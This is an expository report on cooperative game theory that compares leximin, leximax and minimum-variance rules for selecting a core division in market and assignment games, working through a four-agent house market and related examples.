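# Leximin, leximax and minimum variance as fairness rules for choosing a stable division in market games

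## What is a market game, and which divisions of its gains are stable?

Leximin, leximax and minimum variance are three rules for sharing a gain that several people have produced together. Leximin makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Leximax makes the largest share as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. Minimum variance minimizes the average squared distance of the shares from their mean. With no other requirement, all three rules would give everyone the same amount. They can give different divisions when the shares must also be stable, meaning that no group could do better by leaving and working on its own. Cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve through binding agreements, defines this stability precisely, and much of its best-known work concerns markets.

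### Worth, groups and the core

A game with transferable utility consists of a finite set of agents and a number, the worth, for every group of them. A group's worth is the most its members can earn together without help from outsiders. Utility is "transferable" when gains pass between agents like money, so that a group can split its earnings in any way it likes. A division is a list of shares that adds up to the worth of the whole set of agents. The core is the set of divisions in which every group receives at least its own worth. With $x_i$ for the share of agent $i$, $v(S)$ for the worth of a group $S$, and $N$ for everybody, a division is in the core when

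$$\sum_{i\in N} x_i = v(N) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{i\in S} x_i \ge v(S)\ \text{ for every group } S.$$

*On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) traces the core to the mathematicians Lloyd Shapley (1955) and Donald Gillies (1959). Researchers call a point of the core a "core imputation", but this report uses the plainer term "core division".

In a simple glove market, Ann owns a left glove and Bob a right glove. A pair sells for 1, and a single glove sells for nothing. Any split of the 1 between them is in the core, since neither can earn anything alone. If Carol joins with a second right glove, the three still earn 1 in total. Ann and Bob could earn 1 together, so they must receive at least 1 between them in any core division, which leaves nothing for Carol. The same reasoning about Ann and Carol leaves nothing for Bob. The only division in the core now gives Ann everything.

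The core can also be empty. Suppose that any two of three people can earn 1 together, and that all three together also earn only 1. In a core division, each pair must receive at least 1. Adding these three requirements counts each person twice, so the total would have to be at least 1.5, but it is only 1.

That calculation generalizes to a test that Olga Bondareva found in 1963 and Shapley in 1967. Each agent divides one day among the groups they belong to, and a group that works for some fraction of the day earns that fraction of its worth. A game is balanced when no such timetable earns more than $v(N)$. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that a game has a non-empty core exactly when it is balanced. In the three-person game, each pair can work for half a day, which fills everyone's day and earns 1.5. This is more than the 1 available to the three together, so the core is empty. The test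 is of little practical use because, as Vijay Vazirani points out in *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (2023), it involves one variable for every group, and thirty agents form more than a billion groups.

### Market games in the strict sense and the loose one

*On Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1968; published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1969) defines a market as a finite set of traders, each with an initial bundle of divisible goods and a continuous, concave utility function measured in money. Concavity means roughly that a trader's utility from a mixture of two bundles is at least the average of the utilities from each. The worth of a group is the largest total utility its members can reach by redistributing their own goods among themselves. A market game is any game that arises from a market in this way. The paper's central theorem is that a game is a market game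 if and only if it is totally balanced, meaning that the game and all its subgames have non-empty cores. A subgame is the game that remains when only some of the agents are present.

For one half of the proof, each group in the timetable redistributes its goods as well as it can while it runs, and each trader then gets the time-weighted average of the bundles they held in their groups. These averages use exactly the goods that exist, because everyone supplies their goods for one full day. Since the traders' valuations are concave, the averages are worth at least as much to them in total as the timetable earns. The whole market can therefore do at least as well as any timetable, so it is balanced. The same argument applies to any subset of traders, so the game is totally balanced. For the other half, Shapley and Shubik built an artificial "direct market" in which the goods are the agents'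 own time. Each agent starts with one unit, and everyone values a bundle of people's time at the most it could earn when spread over groups. If the original game is totally balanced, this market gives back the original worths.

Every market game has a core, but not every game with a core is a market game, as an example from Shapley and Shubik shows. Four people earn 2 together. Any three earn 1, any two of the first three earn 1, and a pair that includes the fourth earns nothing. Shares of one half each are in the core. But the first three by themselves form the three-person game above, which has no core, so the full game is not a market game. Raising the worth of the first three from 1 to 1.5 gives their subgame a core. It leaves the core of the full game unchanged, because the first three must already receive at least 1.5 in total for each pair of them to get 1. Shapley and Shubik proved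 that every game with a core has the same core as some market game. A rule that depends only on the core therefore chooses the same division in both games.

Competitive outcomes, which arise when everybody trades freely at prices that clear the market, always lie in the core. *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games* (Shapley and Shubik, 1975) shows that, for any core division of any market game, some market generates that game and has that division as its only competitive outcome. The worths alone do not determine which market generated them. Competition therefore gives someone who knows only the worths no reason to prefer one core division to another, so it cannot replace a fairness rule.

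Many writers now use "market game" more loosely. Vazirani (2024), in *Equitable Core Imputations via a New Adaptation of The Primal-Dual Framework*, applies the term to any game in which agents state their utilities in money and may make side payments, and *Stability in Combinatorial Markets with Side Payments* (2026) likewise treats a broad class of markets as cooperative games. Games of this wider kind can have an empty core. For example, the three people above could be tennis players, any two of whom can enter a doubles tournament. Theirs is a market game only in the loose sense. The assignment game, to which most work on leximin and leximax in markets refers, is a market game in both senses. Raghavan and Sudhölter note in *On Assignment Games* that each of its subgames is again an assignment game with a non-empty core, so it is totally balanced.

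### The assignment game

An assignment game is a two-sided market in which gains come from matching pairs. *The Assignment Game I* (Shapley and Shubik, 1971) presents it as a market in houses, where each seller has one house and each buyer wants at most one. If buyer $i$ values seller $j$'s house more than $j$ does, the pair's gain $w_{ij}$ is the difference; otherwise it is zero. The worth of a group is the largest total gain its members can reach by pairing off, and a best matching reaches this maximum for the whole market.

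Finding a best matching is a linear program, a problem of maximising a sum under linear constraints. Let $x_{ij}$ be 1 if $i$ buys from $j$ and 0 if not:

$$\max \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j x_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_i x_{ij}\le 1,\quad x_{ij}\ge 0.$$

The program allows fractions, such as half a house to each of two buyers, but some optimal solution always consists of whole matches, so the relaxation costs nothing. Every linear program has a companion, its dual. Here the dual has one variable for each agent, $y_i$ for buyers and $z_j$ for sellers:

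$$\min \sum_i y_i+\sum_j z_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i+z_j\ge w_{ij},\quad y_i,z_j\ge 0.$$

Shapley and Shubik proved that the core of the assignment game is exactly the set of optimal solutions of this dual. The minimum of the dual equals the maximum of the original problem, so an optimal dual solution divides the worth of the market among the agents. The constraints give each pair at least its own gain. Any larger group earns its worth by splitting into pairs, so adding up the constraints for those pairs shows that it too receives at least its worth. Conversely, a core division must satisfy the constraints for pairs and for single agents, and its total is the dual's minimum, so it is an optimal dual solution.

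The theorem shows that the core is never empty, and it replaces a condition for every group with one for every buyer–seller pair. Ten buyers and ten sellers form over a million groups but only a hundred such pairs. The theorem also implies that no prices can keep everyone in place unless the matching maximizes the total gain. Martinez, Garrido-Lucero and Grandi (2025), in *Stability in Online Assignment Games*, observe that markets where agents arrive one after another often end up with worse matchings, and they measure how far the results are from stable.

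### An example market and its core

This report's running example is a small market that Vazirani uses to compare sharing rules. It has two agents on one side, u1 and u2, and two on the other, v1 and v2. The pair u1–v1 can gain 70, u2–v2 can gain 100, and u1–v2 can gain 110. The pair u2–v1 gains nothing. The agents u1 and u2 can be thought of as buyers, and v1 and v2 as sellers who attach no value to keeping their houses.

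The most valuable single pair is u1–v2, but it is not part of the best matching. If u1 and v2 trade, u2 and v1 are left without a trade and the market earns 110. If each buyer instead buys the house of the seller with the same number, the market earns 70 + 100 = 170.

In any core division, each pair in the best matching shares exactly its own gain. Let *a* be u1's share and *b* be v2's share, so v1 gets 70 − *a* and u2 gets 100 − *b*. No share may be negative, so *a* is at most 70 and *b* is at most 100. The only other requirement is that *a* + *b* be at least 110, since otherwise u1 and v2 could do better by leaving together. With *a* on the horizontal axis and *b* on the vertical axis, these conditions give a right triangle with corners at (10, 100), (70, 40) and (70, 100). The right angle is at (70, 100), and the opposite edge lies on the line *a* + *b* = 110. Every point of the triangle,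 including its edges, is a core division.

| Corner (*a*, *b*) | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 40) | 70 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 170 |
| (10, 100) | 10 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 170 |
| (70, 100) | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 170 |

The total is 170 everywhere in the triangle, so the mean share is always 42.5. Moving from one core division to another only moves money between the members of a matched pair.

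Equal shares of 42.5 are not stable, because u1 and v2 would get 85 together and can earn 110 without the others. Splitting each pair's gain in half fails for the same reason, since u1 would get 35 and v2 would get 50. In every stable division, u1 and v2 together get at least 110 of the 170, so u2 and v1 together get at most 60. The three fairness rules in this report choose three different points on the long edge of the core.

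### Prices and the two extreme points

The same triangle also describes a set of prices. Because the sellers do not value their own houses, each seller's share is the price, so house 1 costs 70 − *a* and house 2 costs *b*. Buyer u1 values house 1 at 70 and house 2 at 110, and is content with house 1 as long as house 2 costs at least 40 more, which means *a* + *b* ≥ 110. Buyer u2 wants only house 2 and will pay up to 100. Prices that satisfy both buyers are competitive prices, because each buyer, choosing alone and looking only at the prices, picks the house that the best matching assigns.

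This holds in every assignment game, where the price of a house is what it is worth to its owner plus the owner's core share. Núñez and Rafels, in *A Survey on Assignment Markets*, state that four sets coincide: the core, the optimal dual solutions, the competitive equilibrium payoffs, and the divisions that no single buyer–seller pair could improve upon. The core and the competitive outcomes agree exactly in the assignment game even with a handful of traders, whereas in markets for divisible goods they usually coincide only in the limit. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (2026) recounts the history of that limit result, from Francis Edgeworth's conjecture of 1881 to Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf's 1963 proof that the core shrinks to the competitive outcomes as an economy is replicated.

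Competitive prices are seldom unique. At the corner (70, 40), house 1 is free and house 2 costs 40. If both prices rise by the same amount, the gap stays at 40 and nobody wants to switch, until the prices reach 60 and 100 and buyer u2 no longer gains from buying. These price changes trace the whole long edge of the triangle. The starting point is the best core division for both buyers and the worst for both sellers, and the end point is the reverse. Shapley and Shubik proved that every assignment game has two such extreme points, which coincide when the core is a single division, and that no two core divisions lie further apart. This is surprising because buyers compete with one another, so one might expect a gain for one to come at the expense of another. Gabrielle Demange in 1982 and Herman Leonard in 1983 showed that, at each extreme point, every agent on the favoured side gets their marginal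 contribution, which is the amount by which the market's worth would fall if they left. Without u2, for example, the best the others can do is 110, so u2's contribution is 60, which is what u2 gets at (70, 40).

The third corner, (70, 100), favours neither side as a whole. House 1 sells for nothing and house 2 sells at the highest price u2 would pay, so u1 and v2 receive all the gains.

The range of stable divisions depends on the market. Shapley and Shubik analyzed an example from the economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, with eight sellers and ten buyers of identical horses. Five horses change hands, and the traders gain $57 in total. In every core division, all horses sell at the same price, which can be anywhere from $21 to $21.50, so the choice of fairness rule makes almost no difference. The core is larger when buyers' tastes differ more. Núñez and Solymosi, in *Lexicographic allocations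 and extreme core payoffs*, note that the core typically contains infinitely many divisions, so some method of selection is needed.

### What the core leaves to individuals

The core protects groups, but it can guarantee an individual very little. Nobody can trade alone, so a single agent has a worth of zero, and the core requires only that their share not be negative. Groups drawn from one side of the market, such as two sellers without a buyer, also have a worth of zero. Vazirani concludes that an arbitrary core division carries no fairness guarantee for individual agents. At the corner (70, 100), for example, both u2 and v1 receive nothing, although the market would lose 60 if either of them left.

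His further remark that a lone agent's profit can be "an arbitrary amount" is too strong, even for his own example. In the core, v2 always gets at least 40 and u1 at least 10, because they could instead pair with each other and earn 110. Agents u2 and v1 have no alternative partner, so their minimum is zero.

Some agents receive nothing in any core division. Vazirani calls an agent essential if every best matching includes them, and he proves that an agent receives a positive share in at least one core division exactly when the agent is essential. If some best matching leaves Carol out, the others can earn the full total without her. Any core division must give them at least that total, so nothing remains for her. Conversely, if every best matching includes an agent, the market's worth falls when that agent leaves, and the agent receives the full amount of that fall at the extreme point that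 favours their side.

This makes Ann the only essential player in the glove market. Either Bob or Carol can be her partner, so both receive nothing, even the one who supplies the glove. The other seller can't attract Ann with a better offer, because she already has 1, the most any pair can earn.

Shapley and Shubik themselves questioned whether this treatment is reasonable. In the horse market, the sixth buyer, who values a horse at $21, buys nothing and receives nothing in any core division. Yet the sellers profit from this buyer's presence, because the buyer's willingness to pay keeps the price from falling below $21. Without the sixth buyer, the floor would drop to $20. Shapley and Shubik explained that the core reflects what a group can do for itself and ignores what it could prevent or spoil for others. For that reason, they thought it an unsatisfactory basis for a theory of bargaining.

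This limit applies to any rule that chooses within the core. Eight of the eighteen horse traders get zero in every core division, so the smallest share is always zero. Because these zeros never change, they do not affect which division leximin, leximax or minimum variance selects. They would distort any measure of how equal the result is, so Vazirani compares only the shares of essential agents. In the example market, the best matching is unique and includes everyone, so all four agents are essential and all four shares count.

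## Which division does each rule choose?

All three rules depend only on the sizes of the shares, not on who holds them. Two core divisions that assign the same four amounts to different people therefore tie under all three.

### The rules as comparisons of lists

Let $x$ be a core division among $n$ agents, and write its shares in ascending order as $x_{(1)}\le x_{(2)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$. Under leximin, $x$ beats another division $y$ if

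$$x_{(k)}>y_{(k)}\quad\text{at the first place } k \text{ where the two ascending lists differ.}$$

Leximin compares two divisions by their smallest shares, then by their second smallest if those are equal, and so on. The leximin division is the core division that beats all others in this comparison. For example, when three people share 24, (4, 4, 16) beats (3, 9, 12) because 4 is more than 3, even though the middle share is 5 lower. The division (3, 9, 12) in turn beats (3, 7, 14) because the smallest shares are equal and 9 is more than 7.

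Leximax compares the lists from the largest share to the smallest and chooses the one with the smaller share at the first place where they differ. It chooses (3, 9, 12) over (4, 4, 16) because 12 is less than 16. It chooses (4, 8, 12) over (3, 9, 12) because the largest shares are equal and 8 is less than 9.

Minimum variance takes every share into account at once. With $m=v(N)/n$ for the mean share, it minimizes

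$$\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-m)^2 .$$

The three-person divisions each have a mean of 8. The variance of (3, 9, 12) is (25 + 1 + 16)/3 = 14 and that of (4, 4, 16) is 32, so minimum variance chooses the first, as leximax does. Between (2, 11, 11) and (4, 8, 12), leximax chooses the first because 11 is less than 12, but minimum variance chooses the second, as leximin does, because the variances are 18 and about 10.7.

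Minimum variance also has a geometric meaning. Because the shares always add up to $nm$, expanding the square gives

$$\sum_i (x_i-m)^2=\sum_i x_i^2-nm^2 ,$$

and the last term is the same for every core division. The division with the smallest variance is therefore also the one with the smallest sum of squares, and the one at the shortest straight-line distance from equal division. Arin, Kuipers and Vermeulen (2008), in *An axiomatic approach to egalitarianism in TU-games*, define the rule by the sum of squares and call it the "least squares" solution. They describe equal division as the ultimate egalitarian outcome, and the least squares solution as the core point closest to it.

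### Origins and names

Applying leximin to the core goes back at least to Arin and Inarra's *Egalitarian solutions in the core* (2001). They derived their "leximin stable allocation" from the Rawlsian criterion of judging a distribution by how the worst-off fare. Mauri Masdeu's 2017 thesis, *Essays on Egalitarianism-Based Solution Concepts for Cooperative TU-Games*, also credits a 1995 manuscript by Elena Yanovskaya. Both the thesis and Arin and colleagues trace the leximax rule to the 2001 paper.

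The rules' names are confusing because they vary between papers. Arin and colleagues and Mauri Masdeu write "lexmin" and "lexmax" for what Vazirani calls leximin and leximax, so "lexmax" also lowers the largest share first. Gangam, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and 𝑏-Matching Games*, use Vazirani's terms with the same meanings. *Monotonicity and egalitarianism* studies leximax without naming it, describing it as the core allocation that "lexicographically minimizes the maximal payoffs".

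In social choice theory, which studies how to rank outcomes for a whole society, "leximax" usually means the opposite rule, which also compares the best-off first but prefers the outcome in which they have more. In the example market, it would choose the corner where u1 gets 70, v2 gets 100, and u2 and v1 get nothing. Some writers on optimization use "leximax" for raising the smallest value first, which is leximin. The meaning therefore depends on whether an author starts from the largest or the smallest value, and on whether the author wants to raise or lower it.

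The meaning of "equitable" has also changed. In his 2023 paper, Vazirani used it for the division with the smallest gap between the largest and smallest share. A year later he used it for leximin and leximax together, and Gangam and colleagues follow the later usage.

### Solving the example market

As before, u1, u2, v1 and v2 receive $a$, $100-b$, $70-a$ and $b$. No share can be negative, and stability requires $a+b\ge 110$.

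In any core division, u2 and v1 together get $170-(a+b)$, which is at most 60, so at least one of them gets 30 or less. The smallest share therefore can't exceed 30, and it equals 30 only if both get 30, which means $b=70$ and $a=40$. The leximin division is (40, 30, 30, 70), in the order u1, u2, v1, v2. No other core division has a smallest share of 30, so leximin doesn't need to compare the second-smallest shares.

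Leximax first minimizes the largest share, which here depends on the other two agents, u1 and v2. Together they get at least 110, so one of them gets at least 55. The largest share can be 55 only if both get exactly 55, so $a=b=55$ and the division is (55, 45, 15, 55).

Minimum variance takes slightly more work. The sum of squares is

$$a^2+(70-a)^2+b^2+(100-b)^2=2(a-35)^2+2(b-50)^2+7450 .$$

Without the stability condition, the best choice would be $a=35$ and $b=50$, the unstable division that splits each pair's gain in half. The whole triangle of core divisions lies beyond the line $a+b=110$ as seen from the point (35, 50), so the nearest core division is the nearest point on that line, provided it falls on the triangle's edge. Substituting $b=110-a$ gives the sum of squares along the line:

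$$S(a)=a^2+(a-10)^2+(70-a)^2+(110-a)^2 ,$$

$$S'(a)=2a+2(a-10)-2(70-a)-2(110-a)=8a-380 .$$

The derivative is zero at $a=47.5$, and the second derivative is 8, so this is a minimum. It gives $b=62.5$, which lies on the edge, and the division is (47.5, 37.5, 22.5, 62.5).

| Rule | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 268.75 |
| Minimum variance | 47.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 212.5 |
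| Leximax | 55 | 45 | 15 | 55 | 268.75 |

The leximin and leximax divisions have the same variance because $S$ is a parabola with its lowest point at 47.5, and both lie 7.5 away from it.

A seller's share is the price of the house, so house 1 costs 30 under leximin, 22.5 under minimum variance and 15 under leximax. House 2 costs 40 more under every rule, so the rules disagree only about the overall price level. Lowering both prices by the same amount moves that amount from each seller to that seller's buyer. Leximin sets prices so that the poorer buyer and the poorer seller get the same amount, 30 each. Leximax does this for the richer buyer and the richer seller, who get 55 each. Minimum variance sets prices so that the two buyers together get as much as the two sellers together, 85 on each side.

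The algebra for minimum variance also works for any assignment game whose best matching is unique. In the core, each matched pair shares its own gain $w$, and if one partner gets $s$, the pair contributes $2(s-w/2)^2+w^2/2$ to the sum of squares. Minimum variance therefore chooses the core division closest, in total squared distance, to an even split within every pair.

The rules can also choose different divisions outside matching markets. Arin and colleagues use a game in which four agents earn 12 together, agents 1 and 2 or agents 1 and 3 can earn 7 as a pair, and every other group earns nothing. Equal shares of 3 are not stable, because agents 1 and 2 would get 6 in total but could earn 7 on their own.

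- Since agents 1 and 2 must get at least 7, agents 3 and 4 get at most 5, and one of them gets at most 2.5. The same holds for agents 2 and 4. Leximin therefore gives (4.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5).
- One of agents 1 and 2 must get at least 3.5, and so must one of agents 1 and 3. Leximax gives (3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 1.5).
- Minimum variance gives (4, 3, 3, 2).

Leximin gives one agent more than the other three, who receive equal shares. Leximax lowers the top share by giving less to agent 4, who has no profitable partner, and the other three agents receive equal shares.

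### Why each rule gives a single answer

If a rule tied two divisions, agents who preferred different ones could still disagree over which to choose. No such ties occur in the core because the core is convex. If two divisions are in the core, so is their average, which gives each agent the midpoint of their two shares. Any group that receives at least its worth in both divisions also does so in the average.

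Leximin chooses only one core division. If two different core divisions tied for first place, their sorted lists would be identical, so the same amounts would go to different people. For example, Ann, Bob and Carol might get (10, 20, 30) in one and (20, 30, 10) in the other. The average of the two, (15, 25, 20), is also in the core, and its smallest share is 15 instead of 10. It therefore ranks above both, so they could not have tied for first.

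Vazirani proves the general case by following the amounts around a cycle. Ann's 10 in the first division is Carol's in the second, Carol's 30 in the first is Bob's in the second, and Bob's 20 in the first is Ann's in the second, completing the cycle. Averaging replaces the entries in the cycle with averages of neighbouring entries, which raises the smallest one. His written proof assumes that each cycle runs through the amounts in order of size, which longer cycles need not do, but the result can be proved without that assumption and without using cycles. The agents whose shares differ between the two divisions together hold the same list of amounts in both. Let $c$ be the smallest amount on that list. Each of these agents gets at least $c$ in both divisions and more than $c$ in at least one, so each agent's average is above $c$. Averaging therefore raises the lowest entry in their part of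 the list and leaves everyone else's shares unchanged, so the whole list improves.

The proof for leximax is the mirror image, with the largest amount in place of the smallest. For minimum variance, the uniqueness follows from an identity. If $p$ and $q$ are two core divisions and $e$ is equal division, then

$$\left\|\tfrac{p+q}{2}-e\right\|^2=\tfrac12\|p-e\|^2+\tfrac12\|q-e\|^2-\tfrac14\|p-q\|^2 ,$$

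where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squares of the entries. If $p$ and $q$ are equally far from equal division and are not the same, the last term makes their average strictly closer. Mathematicians call this property strict convexity. There is always a winner to find, because the core is a closed and bounded set.

Vazirani credits the economist Hervé Moulin with showing that leximin chooses a unique division in convex games, where an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group inside it. Vazirani presents his own proof as extending this result to every game with a core, but Arin and colleagues had already stated the extension in 2008, for both leximin and leximax, based on a lemma in Moulin's 1988 book.

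These proofs use only convexity, so they work for any convex set of divisions. Gangam and colleagues rely on this in games where the leximin core division is computationally hard to find. They apply the two rules to a smaller convex part of the core, where each again chooses exactly one division. Uniqueness can fail when gains come in indivisible units. If two people must share a single coin, (0, 1) and (1, 0) tie under all three rules, and the better division, (½, ½), is impossible because the coin can't be split.

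Because each rule chooses a single division, it gives equal shares to any two agents who can be swapped without changing the worth of any group. Swapping their shares in the chosen division gives another core division with the same sorted list of shares, so if the two shares differed, the divisions would tie and the choice would not be unique. Agents 2 and 3 in the four-person game are interchangeable in this way, so each rule gives them equal shares.

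### Agents who always receive nothing

An agent in an assignment game is essential if every best matching includes them. Only essential agents can receive anything in the core. Suppose Carol joins the example market as a third buyer who could gain 20 from house 1 and nothing from house 2. The best matching is still worth 170 and leaves her out, so she receives nothing in every core division.

Such a zero does not change which division the rules choose. For leximin and leximax, this is because adding the same entries to two lists never changes which of them ranks higher, which Mauri Masdeu cites as well known. Adding a zero does not change the sum of squares either.

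Once Carol is added, a rule that only maximizes the smallest share, without going on to the second smallest, rates every core division as equally good, because the smallest share is zero in all of them. The mean and variance also become misleading. If the original four have shares of (47.5, 37.5, 22.5, 62.5), adding Carol lowers the mean from 42.5 to 34 and raises the variance from 212.5 to 459, although no one's share has changed. This is why Vazirani counts only essential agents.

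Even if Carol's share is left out of the comparison, she still affects which divisions are stable. She could offer to trade with v1, and since her own share is zero, v1 must get at least 20 in any core division. The leximin division gives v1 30 and the minimum variance division gives v1 22.5, so both remain stable. The leximax division gives v1 only 15, so it is no longer in the core. The price of house 1 must rise to at least 20, so u1 gets at most 50 and v2 must get at least 60. Leximax now chooses (50, 40, 20, 60) for the original four.

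All three rules pick the top division in a fixed ranking. If the core shrinks but still contains the chosen division, that division still ranks highest, so the rule picks it again. Arin and colleagues call this property "independence of irrelevant core allocations".

### Minimum spread

The spread of a division is its largest share minus its smallest, counted among essential agents. Vazirani (2024), in *Fair Core Imputations for the Assignment Game*, the revision of his *Equitable Core Imputations* dated November 2025, adds minimum spread to leximin and leximax as a third rule. The idea already appeared in 2023, when Vazirani wrote it as a linear program with an upper limit $\alpha$ and a lower limit $\beta$ on the shares:

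$$\min\ \alpha-\beta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta\le x_i\le\alpha\ \text{ for every essential agent } i,\quad x \text{ in the core}.$$

The program for minimum spread combines the first step of leximax, which minimizes $\alpha$ to find the lowest possible largest share, with the first step of leximin, which maximizes $\beta$ to find the highest possible smallest share.

The revised paper's abstract describes the rule as minimizing the gap between the largest and smallest "positive payoffs". Taken literally, this would be a different and much worse rule. In the example market, the core division (70, 50, 0, 50) gives v1 nothing, yet the gap between its positive shares is only 20. Because v1 is essential, v1's zero has to count, which makes the spread 70.

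Counted properly, the smallest spread in the example market is 40. In every core division, v2's share exceeds v1's by $b-(70-a)=a+b-70$, which is at least 40 because $a+b$ is at least 110. To keep the spread at exactly 40, $a+b$ must equal 110, v1 must have the smallest share and v2 the largest. On that edge, the shares are

$$u_1=a,\quad u_2=a-10,\quad v_1=70-a,\quad v_2=110-a .$$

Agent v1 has the smallest share when $a-10\ge 70-a$, that is, when $a$ is at least 40. Agent v2 has the largest when $a\le 110-a$, that is, when $a$ is at most 55. Every value of $a$ from 40 to 55 gives a spread of 40.

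Minimum spread therefore leaves a segment of core divisions tied. Leximin is at one end, with shares from 30 to 70, leximax is at the other, with shares from 15 to 55, and minimum variance is at the midpoint. The price of house 1 can be anywhere from 15 to 30 without affecting the spread, although that price decides whether v1 gets 15 or 30. The averaging argument for uniqueness fails here because averaging two divisions with the same spread need not reduce it. The four-person game has the same problem, since its leximin, minimum variance and leximax divisions all have the smallest possible spread, 2.

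In larger markets, the spread also doesn't depend on the shares between the largest and the smallest. Shares of (10, 30, 30, 50) and (10, 11, 49, 50) both have a spread of 40, though the second is more unequal. Minimum spread needs a second criterion to produce a single division, and in the example market, switching that criterion between leximin and leximax moves 15 between each buyer and seller.

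## Who gains and who pays under each rule?

In the example market, moving from the leximax division to the leximin division raises both house prices by 15, so each buyer pays 15 more and each seller receives 15 more.

| | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximax | 55 | 45 | 15 | 55 |
| Change | −15 | −15 | +15 | +15 |
| Leximin | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 |

Seller v1, the poorest of the four, gains 15, which doubles its share. Seller v2 also gains 15, although nobody had more than v2 to begin with. v2's gain comes out of buyer u2's share, leaving u2 tied with v1 for the smallest.

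Stability requires this second payment. If only house 1 became more expensive, u1 would prefer house 2, so the price of house 2 has to rise too. The payoffs of v1 and v2 therefore move together here, both when leximin raises v1's and when leximax lowers v2's.

Vazirani describes leximax as making the rich less rich and thereby, indirectly, the poor richer. This is only partly true in his own example. Switching from leximin to leximax raises u2's share from 30 to 45 but lowers v1's from 30 to 15. The total is fixed, so whatever the richest lose goes to other agents, but not necessarily to the poorest. In the four-person game, the same switch takes 1 each from agent 1, who had the most, and agent 4, who was tied for the least, and gives the money to agents 2 and 3.

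Every core division distributes the full worth, so none of these moves wastes anything, and the rules differ only in who gets what. The 2026 paper *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* defines the "price of fairness" as the fraction of the largest possible total that a fair allocation gives up. It treats this price as a serious question for max-min fairness, but in a core the price is always zero.

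### What a small transfer is worth

Suppose one dollar passes from a richer agent $j$ to a poorer agent $i$. The sum of squares changes by

$$(x_i+1)^2+(x_j-1)^2-x_i^2-x_j^2=-2(x_j-x_i)+2 .$$

Under minimum variance, the effect of moving a dollar from one agent to another depends only on the gap between their payoffs, so the rule gives no special weight to poverty. Moving a dollar from an agent with 20 to one with 10 lowers the sum of squared payoffs by 18, and so does moving a dollar from an agent with 70 to one with 60.

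Leximin and leximax tie in variance because of this property. The net changes in the table above are the same as if u2 had paid 15 to v1 and u1 had paid 15 to v2. The first payment turns shares of 45 and 15 into 30 and 30, which lowers the sum of squares by 450. The second turns 55 and 55 into 40 and 70, which raises the sum by 450. Shorrocks and Foster (1987), in *Transfer Sensitive Inequality Measures*, call this kind of change a "favourable composite transfer", which combines a transfer to someone richer with a transfer to someone poorer lower down the distribution. The leximin division is less unequal than the leximax one under any measure that gives extra weight to transfers lower down, in their sense. Someone who gives extra weight to transfers near the top would rank the two the other way.

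Leximin and leximax take these two attitudes to their limits. When 160 is divided among four people, leximin ranks (11, 11, 11, 127) above (10, 50, 50, 50) because its smallest share is 11 rather than 10, even though two people get 39 less and the fourth gets 77 more. Leximax ranks (0, 22, 69, 69) above (30, 30, 30, 70) because its largest share is 69 rather than 70, even though one person is left with nothing. Minimum variance reverses both rankings.

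### How many people pay

The number of people also affects the three rules differently. Suppose ten identical pairs replace the pair u2–v2 in the example market. Each pair can gain 100, u1 could gain 110 with any of the ten sellers, and no other new match is worth anything. Each of the ten houses must then cost at least 40 more than house 1, or u1 will want to switch.

| Rule | u1 | v1 | Each of ten buyers | Each of ten sellers |
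|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Leximax | 55 | 15 | 45 | 55 |
| Minimum variance | 57.7 | 12.3 | 47.7 | 52.3 |

The leximin and leximax shares are the same as in the original market. Under leximin, v1 still gets 30, but ten buyers instead of one now each pay 15 more than under leximax, and the money goes to ten well-off sellers. The minimum variance division does change with the number of pairs. A higher price for house 1 would widen the gap inside ten other pairs, and the ten small increases in the sum of squares would outweigh the benefit to v1. Minimum variance was a compromise between the other two rules in the original market, but here it gives v1 even less than leximax does.

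### One family of rules

All three rules belong to one family, which minimizes

$$\frac{1}{p(p-1)}\sum_i x_i^{\,p}$$

over the core for some number $p$. When $p$ is above 1 or below 0, the factor in front is positive, and the rule simply minimizes the sum of the shares raised to the power $p$. Between 0 and 1 the factor is negative, so the rule maximizes that sum. The formula breaks down at 0 and 1 themselves, but the rules on either side of each value converge. At $p=0$ the limiting rule maximizes the product of the shares.

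Setting $p=2$ gives minimum variance. As $p$ rises towards infinity, the chosen division approaches leximax, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity, it approaches leximin. Economists use the same family to measure inequality. Cowell (2006), in *Inequality*, calls it the "generalised entropy" class and divides each income by the mean, which does not affect the choice within one core. He notes that a high positive power makes the index very sensitive to transfers at the top, while a negative power makes it sensitive to transfers among the poor.

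For a given $p$, a small transfer from $j$ to $i$ improves the objective, per dollar, by

$$\frac{x_j^{\,p-1}-x_i^{\,p-1}}{p-1}.$$

At $p=2$ this is the gap $x_j-x_i$. The second column of the next table compares two small transfers across equal gaps, one from an agent with 20 to an agent with 10 and the other from an agent with 70 to an agent with 60. Each entry is the value of the first transfer divided by the value of the second.

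| $p$ | Lower transfer relative to upper | u1's share | v1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (leximin) | unlimited | 40 | 30 |
| −5 | 76,000 | 40.4 | 29.6 |
| −1 | 102 | 42.3 | 27.7 |
| 0 (largest product) | 21 | 43.5 | 26.5 |
| 1 (limit) | 4.5 | 45.3 | 24.7 |
| 2 (minimum variance) | 1 | 47.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 49.7 | 20.3 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 52.6 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 0.00002 | 54.5 | 15.5 |
| ∞ (leximax) | 0 | 55 | 15 |

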